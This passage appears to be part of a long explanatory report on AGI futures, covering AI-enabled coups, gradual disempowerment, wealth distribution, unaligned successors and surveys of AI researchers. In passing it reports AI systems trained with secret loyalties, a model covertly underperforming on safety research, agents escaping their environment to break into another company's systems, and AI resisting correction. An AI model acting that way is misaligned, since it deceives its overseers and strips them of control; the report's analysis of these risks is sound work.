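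The range of futures that would count as close to the best possible also depends on whether there is a limit to how good a future can get. If value keeps growing in proportion to the amount of good life, as it does in Bostrom's count, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To come close to the best possible future, a society would have to settle nearly all the galaxies within reach and use them in almost the best way.

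Someone could avoid this by capping the value of the future, so that beyond a certain point more good makes little difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most capped views are demanding too. Suppose a paradise around one star is already worth half the maximum, and good and bad things are totalled separately and weighted equally. A single star system of misery then subtracts half the maximum, so a civilisation with 10^22 flourishing stars and one miserable one reaches at most 50% of the maximum.

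The problem disappears if the good stars can cancel out the miserable one before the cap applies. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that version implausible too. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, adding one pleasant solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one. That is odd, but so is saying that one bad star spoils 10^22 good ones. A reader could reasonably prefer the first view, in which case many more possible futures would count as eutopia.

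Even if the target is small, AGI optimists needn't give up much of what they hope for. A world without disease or poverty would be immensely better than the present one, even if it were only a tenth as good as the best possible future. The argument matters more for deciding what to work on. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century without extinction or an AI takeover, and that the future would then be 10% as good as the best possible one. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the best future's value in expectation. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%, which is 36 times as much.

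He doesn't conclude that people should stop working on survival, because improving a distant civilisation may be much harder than preventing its destruction. He puts the two kinds of work "in the same ballpark". But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include a pleasant civilisation stuck for ever at a tenth of its potential.

### How people might reach it anyway

Even if few possible futures are very good, people could reach one if they were aiming for it. Superintelligent advisers could help them explore more moral arguments in an afternoon than philosophers have in three thousand years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would end up agreeing. People with different values agree today about health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure can build a hospital with someone who cares about knowledge,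 but once they can redesign minds and planets, each may regard the other's ideal world as a waste.

People might also ignore what their AI advisers tell them. If an AI proved to a man that, after a thousand years of reflection, he would see no special reason to spend money on a birthday present for his wife, he would probably buy the present anyway. People could also choose AIs that share their outlook, as politicians already do with advisers.

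MacAskill and Moorhouse think the prospects for moral agreement are limited whether or not there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If there are, careful thinkers may discover them, but most people may find them alien and not care. If there aren't, there is nothing to lead people with different starting points to the same answer. Past moral progress offers only modest reassurance, because much of it came from groups who fought for their own rights, which chickens can't do, and developers could design digital workers never to complain.

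Wealth might make people more generous. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay predicted that resources would be so plentiful that selfish wishes would be satisfied almost at once, leaving the rest of the universe for the welfare of others. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires now give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes could earn. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit. A person might want more galaxies than a rival, or always want another thousand years of pleasure.

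They are more hopeful about trade between people who never come to agree. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other 20 billion galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The bargain works because the groups want different things. Two religions that each wanted to fill the universe with worship of their own god would have much less to trade.

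People who can bargain with each other can also threaten each other. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless an animal lover paid. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and suffering counted for a hundred times as much as happiness, the suffering would outweigh all the good in the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this.

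Other obstacles could arise before any bargaining began. A majority might ban what a minority valued most, or the first people to reach other stars might claim them all. If only a few people held power, the groups with the best ideas might have nothing to bargain with. Given all this, MacAskill expects a future without a catastrophe to achieve 5% to 10% of what it could. This figure is his own judgement, and he had earlier put it below 1%.

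He therefore suggests aiming for a halfway stage, which he calls "viatopia". At that stage, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make large decisions slowly and keep their options open. Aligned AGI could help create it, but only if the people the AGI obeyed wanted it.

### When AI obeys a few people

Dictators have always needed people to arrest the opposition, run the power stations and collect the taxes, and any of those people may refuse. In August 1991, the coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

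Tom Davidson and two colleagues explained in 2025 how obedient AI could remove this protection. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company might train a secret loyalty into its models, which would spread through the army and government before anyone noticed. Or a few people at the leading laboratory might keep its best system to themselves and use it for hacking, strategy and weapons design. Alignment with the plotters would help them in every case, since a system with its own aims might refuse or betray them.

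Such a regime might also last much longer than earlier ones. MacAskill points out that rulers die, can't fully control their successors' values and have to fear rebellion and foreign powers. AGI could watch for rebels, defend the country and keep its institutions following the founder's wishes for as long as the machines ran, and the medicine that optimists hope for could keep the founder alive.

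The best reply is that developers can build AI that refuses to help. They could train it to reject illegal orders, let outsiders search it for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems so that no group has a decisive lead. A well-designed army of machines might then be harder to corrupt than an army of frightened young soldiers.

This would be a real protection, but the people it is meant to restrain may be able to remove it. Anyone who controls a model's training could change the values of every copy overnight, which nobody could do to every soldier in an army. People outside the company or government that owns the AI therefore need the power to protect the safeguards, and they need it before a crisis.

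Plotters would have to rely on AI to seize power and would have few people left to supervise it, so a system that had been hiding its misalignment could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful conspirator. It also means that AI-assisted coups and AI takeovers aren't really separate dangers, because attempting a coup would make an AI takeover easier.

### When institutions no longer need people

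People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. They argued that governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI did the work and the fighting, and companies run by AI traded mainly with one another, those reasons would weaken.

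Each step might look sensible. A bank lets AI approve its loans because the AI makes fewer mistakes. A ministry lets AI draft its regulations, and they improve. After twenty years, the officials no longer understand the regulations well enough to object to them, and a bank that returned to human judgement would go out of business. The changes would also reinforce one another. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would listen to them more than to its citizens, and the companies could pay for very persuasive AI to win over any citizens who complained.

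Perfectly obedient AI wouldn't prevent this, since every system in the story already does what its owner wants. Competition between owners causes the problem. A company's directors might all prefer a world where people still make the decisions, yet replace their staff with AI because their rivals are doing so.

Optimists can answer that aligned AI would warn people of the danger, so voters could change the law while they still had the power. People can also have influence without being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Rulers who live off oil need little from their citizens, and many treat them badly, but Norway was a firmly established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

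I find the example of pensioners less reassuring than that of Norway. Workers protect pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, but AI companies don't expect to be in the position of unemployed people. Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of the need that helped create them. If so, much depends on how strong those institutions are when AGI arrives.

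### Who would own the abundance?

Most people live mainly on wages or on support from someone who earns them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so the economy now distributes most of its income through jobs. If machines could do those jobs more cheaply, the money would go to whoever owned the machines. Keep The Future Human, a website that argues against building AGI, predicts much higher income inequality "at bare minimum", and possibly mass unemployment, on a timescale too short for society to adjust.

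The effect on wages depends on how much work is automated. As long as some essential work still needed people, nurses and electricians could become very well paid. Labour's share of income would collapse only if machines could do almost everything, which is also what the most ambitious versions of abundance require.

Suppose total income is now 100, with 67 going to workers, and AGI makes the economy ten times as large while labour's share falls to 5%. The last column adds a 10% tax on the owners' income, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone.

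| | Today | With AGI | With AGI and the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 67 | 50 | 50 |
| Shared-out tax | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Left to owners | 33 | 950 | 855 |

Without the tax, workers as a group end up with less than they have now, even though the economy is ten times as rich. Cheaper goods don't make up for the loss, because these figures already account for prices. With the tax, ordinary people receive more than twice today's wages, and the owners are still about 26 times as rich as before.

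The best answer to the worry about distribution is that in a rich enough world, a small tax would pay for everyone to live well. Even quite selfish owners might accept it to avoid trouble. People would still have to find something to do without jobs, but they wouldn't be poor.

The obstacle to collecting the tax is political. Owners with 95% of all income would have plenty of money to spend on avoiding it, and a national government can tax only what it can reach. If AI replaced call-centre workers in Manila and the profits went to companies in California, Filipino voters would have no say over the tax. Widespread ownership of shares, perhaps through national or international funds, would give people a claim on the profits that didn't depend on each year's election, but it would be easiest to arrange before the shares became enormously valuable.

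Ownership of space raises the same problem on a larger scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the first wave of settlement may claim nearly all the resources anyone will ever have. If the law let the first to arrive keep what they found, a few companies could own most of the galaxies. Equal shares for everyone alive would be fairer, although some people would waste their shares or use them cruelly.

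### Would a future run by unaligned AI be worthless?

Matthew Barnett, whose case for accelerating AI rests on the interests of people alive today, has questioned how much worse the long-run future would be without alignment. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the Earth without a civilisation, but a misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably build one. MacAskill makes the same observation and concludes that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run must think the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours.

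Barnett considers this from the standpoint of total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare regardless of whose it is. If unaligned AIs had experiences and got what they wanted, their lives would count as much as human ones. Those lives could have value even if the AIs' aims were strange, since an AI might get real satisfaction from paperclips, as people do from luxury watches.

Barnett expects such AIs to be conscious. Humans and octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how the brain processes information, which a machine could copy. Barnett thinks even unaligned AIs would probably share many human ideas about what matters, because they learn from human writing.

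He adds that people are poor utilitarians. Most want to leave wilderness alone rather than fill it with happy minds, and he expects them to spend the wealth from AGI mainly on themselves and their families. He therefore thinks the value of alignment, from a total utilitarian point of view, is very uncertain and plausibly close to zero.

Barnett still thinks alignment clearly benefits people alive today, who would like to survive and become rich. But he rejects the idea that the human species has a special value beyond that of its members, and without that idea he sees much less reason to delay AI.

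Barnett's case is weakest on consciousness. Two animals with nervous systems are little evidence that AIs in data centres would be conscious, and Soares expects a misaligned superintelligence to leave hardly any conscious experience behind. The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a less charitable comparison than Barnett's. He wrote that people like to imagine AIs as humanity's children, but that it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise its profits.

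*Better Futures* lends some unexpected support to Barnett's argument. People often prefer a human future because they think humans would come to agree with one another after enough reflection, while AIs would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this. If only a tiny share of possible futures would be eutopias, shared human instincts are too vague to guide everyone to one. Something about morality itself would have to lead people there, and it might lead AIs there too.

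Even so, the uncertainty favours keeping people in charge. If humans remain in control and later become convinced that AIs can live good lives, they can create as many as they like. If an AI without experiences takes over, there may be nobody left to discover the mistake. And on most moral views, killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong even if their successors were happy.

### AGI that obeys nobody in particular

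The philosopher Simon Friederich also questions whether alignment should be the goal, but his concern is for people and democracy. He defines alignment narrowly, as a system always trying to do what its operators want. Such an AGI would give its operators enormous power, which he thinks somebody would almost certainly abuse eventually. Even if the first operators were kind, they could change or lose their position to someone worse.

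He applies Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of risk. Misalignment is a danger of the transition to AGI, and it nearly vanishes once developers learn how to prevent it. The danger from obedient AGI lasts as long as the AGI exists. If there were a 1% chance each year that its operators would use it to impose a permanent tyranny, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be only 37%.

Friederich looks for ways to make obedient AGI safe and finds none very promising. Rival operators might deter one another as nuclear powers do, but nuclear deterrence relies on everyone knowing when somebody has used a bomb, and an AGI could attack in ways that were easy to deny. A parliament could allow only elected leaders to use the AGI and set rules for them. But if a president broke the rules, the AGI would still obey the president, like an army loyal to its commander rather than to the constitution.

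He proposes that democracies build AGI as an "intergenerational social project" that doesn't belong to any particular people. It would help meet everyone's needs and respect their rights, and it would resist anyone who tried to take it over. To do this it would need some goals of its own, and people would live with it in a kind of symbiosis. He compares it to a constitutional court and to a university, which has its own standards and resists politicians who want particular findings. Private companies might still run it, as they run many electricity networks.

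Friederich suggests that if democracies built such an AGI first and their economies boomed, they could share the wealth with other countries on condition that those countries adopted democratic norms and human rights. This would require speed, and he concedes that hurrying would be very dangerous if misalignment is the larger risk. In that case, he thinks slowing down is the better strategy.

Much of Friederich's disagreement with alignment researchers is about words. If alignment means matching what humanity wants, as well as what a developer wants, then an AGI that protected everyone's rights would count as aligned. Friederich accepts that some people would describe his proposal this way, but he objects to making AGI obedient.

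The great advantage of an obedient AGI, however, is that people can correct it. An AGI that resisted takeover by a dictator might also resist engineers who had found a mistake in its values, because the two could look much the same to it. Friederich's design is safest if developers get those values right at the first attempt, which MIRI thinks they can't do. A compromise would be an AGI that accepts correction through a lawful process involving several institutions, but refuses to help any one person escape the law. Developers would still have to teach it to tell a lawful process from a convincing imitation.

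## What do AI researchers themselves expect?

Most AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm, but many also see a real chance of disaster. Estimates of how many depend on whom pollsters ask and how they word the question.

### Hope and fear in the same person

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) is the clearest measurement of what AI researchers expect. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, most of them at the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, invited researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. Of those invited, 15% (2,778 people) took part.

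Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a standard at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction).

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Many researchers, and not only a few company heads, therefore believe that AGI will probably go well while fearing that it could end humanity.

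But few of these researchers were confident of a utopia. Their median chance of an extremely good outcome was 10%, down from 20% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three, but that figure includes harms much milder than extinction.

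The answers give the odds of an extremely good outcome, but they don't show how much better than the present world respondents thought it would be. A researcher who imagined cheap energy and a cure for cancer would have used the same category as one who imagined settling the galaxy.

### What worries researchers most

A University College London (UCL) team found very different results when it surveyed people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint site (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024, had a response rate of 7.6%, and analysed 4,260 answers. Among these respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

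They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 free-text answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues call these results a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

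The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the safety category was that AGI is approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety". All five categories together make up at most 12%, which would be comparable to malicious use, the largest category. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories, and some people who worry about control aren't thinking of extinction.

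A bigger difficulty is that a researcher's top worry doesn't show how seriously they take other risks. Many drivers will say repair bills are their biggest worry about owning a car, but they still wear seat belts because a fatal crash is unlikely but far worse. Similarly, a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of fake videos is nearly certain may well name the videos.

In an earlier survey, Grace and colleagues had researchers rate eleven scenarios separately, and 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 8.8% of the UCL respondents made misinformation their top worry. Asking for a top worry leaves out people who take a risk seriously but worry more about another, so the 3.4% who chose existential risk are not everyone who takes it seriously. In the earlier survey, each scenario drew substantial or extreme concern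 from more than 30% of researchers, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe.

The 87% includes people who said the risks and benefits balance, and someone who expects either a golden age or extinction could honestly choose that answer.

### The dispute over how to ask

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that demanding a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, paid for the survey.

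A person who has never thought about extinction may write 5% when a survey asks for its probability, simply because 0% looks arrogant. An open question that doesn't mention extinction avoids this problem. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says its answers are valuable for showing how researchers see the risks now, rather than for predicting anything. As a record of current views, the survey is good evidence that extinction isn't the first risk most researchers think of.

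Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and their own data show how unstable the estimates are. They asked some researchers for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 47% answered 10% or more. They asked others for the chance of the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. This event is narrower, so it can't be more likely, yet 51% answered 10% or more. Chance could explain the gap, but the second figure should have been lower.

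Answers about dates were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment with members of the public, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events.

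The 5% figure is a rough measure of researchers' opinions, not a measure of the risk itself. The broader finding, that a majority of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or something comparable, is more reliable because it held across four differently worded questions. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher figures, which is hard to explain if the numbers came only from people guessing at an unfamiliar question.

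Low response rates are a problem for both teams. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If none of the researchers who ignored the invitation agreed, the share among everyone contacted would be only about 9%. That worst case is unlikely because respondents received payment, the invitation gave few hints about the subject, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. The UCL team offered no payment and expects some self-selection among its respondents too.

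### High risks and high benefits

A third survey, by Bao and colleagues (2025), asked 2,352 AI scientists how they saw AI's risks and benefits, then used statistics to group people with similar answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical.

Among the public, only 21.2% were ambivalent, while 4.4% were positive and 25.3% sceptical. Scientists were more hopeful than the public, but many were both hopeful and worried. This supports Grace and colleagues' main finding using a method that doesn't share the main weakness of theirs, although Bao's response rate was also low, at 8%.

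The Pew Research Center also found that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed were more optimistic about AI than the American public, though both groups wanted more regulation. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls scientists, economists and others, asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5% of the experts expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 42.0% of the public. About two-thirds of each group thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

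Public opinion is mixed, however. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. In another poll that month, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

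### Why safety researchers give higher numbers

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than other researchers do. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in the field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median among the 59 who agreed to share their answers was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

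| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | As for the AI researchers, if AI advances "unimpeded" | about 50% |

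Grace and colleagues report the estimates of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The Harvard audience answered before the event began, so the speakers hadn't yet influenced their answers. The paper attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers partly to self-selection, since people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to attend an event about that risk.

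People's views on AI risk also affect which careers they choose, so neither safety leaders nor the researchers working to improve AI are a neutral sample. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand has little reason to work on it full time, so a poll of safety leaders mostly reaches people who had already decided the risk was high. Conversely, someone who thinks AGI will probably be a disaster may not want to spend a career improving AI.

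The questions in the table also differ. The safety leaders' figure covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and it includes disempowerment, which respondents interpreted differently. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought people might lose control of a future that was still good.

Differences in knowledge might explain part of the gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Most of those surveyed didn't know one of the debate's central arguments, instrumental convergence, which is MIRI's argument that power helps an AI achieve almost any goal. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of it, but this can't be right, because 37% knew at least a little about it in the detailed results.

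Learning the argument might not convince them. People who already worry about AI read more about safety, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on the subject. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar than other experts with some harder ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they too lack relevant knowledge.

Expectations about AGI itself seem to matter at least as much, since a researcher can accept the arguments about misalignment and still not worry if they think AGI is a century away. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more likely than academics to believe that existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% of all the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of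 those who didn't.

Yet the two camps agree on some things despite their different estimates. In Field's survey, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that the loudest warnings are exaggerated and that the danger still deserves serious work.

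### What researchers want done about speed

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Only 39% chose a faster rate, while 27% chose the current one and 35% a slower one. Since 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, many of these optimists clearly did not want AI to advance faster. Researchers agreed much more about safety, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

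Opinion may have shifted since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, but researchers were then asked what pace would make them optimistic, which isn't the same as backing a policy.

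The American public is more cautious. In an October 2026 poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says AI "could help create a dramatically better future" and warns that its progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The signatures show that this mix of hope and alarm is common inside the companies, but the share of employees who hold it is unknown because nobody counted those who read the statement and declined to sign.

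### Answers from before 2026

Most of these answers are out of date. Grace and colleagues' respondents replied in 2023 and the UCL team's in 2024, before the mathematical breakthroughs and most of the alarming incidents described earlier. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), but they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by January 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still used the 2023 figures for researchers' views in November 2026.

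AI has already advanced faster than some of the forecasts. In 2023, the researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics about twenty years after it could write a bestselling novel, and so in the 2040s at the earliest. An OpenAI model solved one in 2026, when it disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The median forecast of the expert panel of spring 2026 was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed in May, testers had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

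These misses suggest that researchers' forecasts put AGI too late. They don't show whether the researchers were too hopeful or too fearful about its effects, and faster progress brings both the cures and the dangers sooner.

The incidents of 2026 probably pushed opinion towards fear. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development work in response. That month, Paul Christiano, by then at Anthropic, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led a survey of national security leaders, said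 in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the recent cases of models escaping control all came after her survey closed, and that she was sure they would have changed the results.

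## Why do people who fear AGI build it?

Christiano works for one of the companies whose technology he warns about, and he isn't unusual there. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

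People who fear AGI but build AI anyway mostly say that somebody will build AGI whatever they do, so it had better be somebody careful. They add that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour, and that the benefits justify some risk.

### The builders' case

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he came to build a technology that worried him. He began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else could. He soon concluded that AI would also be dangerous, and he calls the question of whether to work in the field at all "haunting".

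Amodei's answer depends on his view that developers can change the risk by how they train and test their models, and by whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. Some critics instead picture building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If they were right, a careful developer would be no safer than a careless one, and the only decision would be whether to build AI at all.

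He also thinks stopping is infeasible. Many organisations can now build powerful AI, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to get there first. On this view, AGI would still arrive if Anthropic withdrew, and the people who built it would be less careful on average. He says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers who study weaker models could miss them. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research but found essentially none of this behaviour in an earlier model. But researchers who need access to the best model don't have to help build a better one. Amodei himself wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as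 employees. If companies did that, safety researchers would have much less need for a frontier laboratory of their own.

### The race to the top

Amodei's most distinctive argument is that a leading company can start a "race to the top". It publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He stresses that the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

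Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likes the story that Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he points out that job applicants have to show that they fit in, so they may praise those practices whether or not that is why they applied. His larger complaint is that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. If he is right that even the best company's safety practices are "woefully inadequate", raising every company to that standard isn't worth the extra speed.

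Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leader pulls others upwards more strongly but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that a company can start a race to the top from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if the existing companies build AGI and C the risk if a careful newcomer does. The newcomer has a probability q of being first. Its example lowers its rivals' risk by b, but extra competition leaves everyone less time and raises the risk by s, whoever wins. The newcomer makes the world safer if

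q × (R − C) + (1 − q) × b > s

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but suppose R is 30%, C is 10%, the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being first, and its example is worth 3 percentage points. The left side is then about 8.7 points. Founding the company reduces the risk of catastrophe if the extra speed adds less than that, and increases it if the extra speed adds more.

By moving fast, one AI company can probably speed up others considerably. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, which would give it a longer lead. OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 in 2020, which led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and caught the attention of Chinese companies. Hao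 concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else put unlimited money into scaling until OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

If Hao is right, "somebody will build it anyway" was partly a self-fulfilling prediction. But Google researchers had already invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and somebody would probably have scaled it up before long. The argument is more convincing today than it was in 2019, because several leading companies are now close to one another in progress and one could leave without delaying AGI by much. They reached this position partly because people acted on the argument when it was weaker.

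### How distrust founded the laboratories

OpenAI began with the same reasoning. In May 2015, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. They and their co-founders made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it could put the public's interests ahead of investors'.

OpenAI's 2018 charter included a plan for avoiding a race. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. This was an unusual promise for a laboratory, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified.

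OpenAI, then a nonprofit, soon needed more money for computers than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. When OpenAI tried to loosen the nonprofit's control in 2025, former employees filed a court brief. Fortune reported that they accused it of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. OpenAI had to finish the change by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. It finished in October, and the nonprofit kept formal control of the new company. Rudolf and Florence had already written that "profit and product considerations" were increasingly capturing OpenAI.

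The founders may have meant well. But staying ahead takes an enormous amount of money, and the people who provide it expect something in return, so a careful company that insists on leading has to become more like the companies it was worried about.

Distrust of existing developers kept leading people to start new ones. Amodei and several colleagues fell out with OpenAI's leaders and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Musk started xAI in 2023, and a year later OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. These founders could all sincerely believe that the world needed a more responsible developer, even though each new company gave the existing developers another rival to worry about.

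### How careful companies end up racing

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Nolan reports that Coxon thinks OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would act as responsibly as they will. Staff at any rival could reason the same way.

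Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to go slowly or hurry. Both only want AGI to turn out well, and each believes it is the more careful of the two. The numbers below are illustrative.

- If both go slowly, each sees a 90% chance of a good outcome.
- If only one hurries, it gets to AGI first. It gives itself an 80% chance of success, but its rival gives it only 50%.
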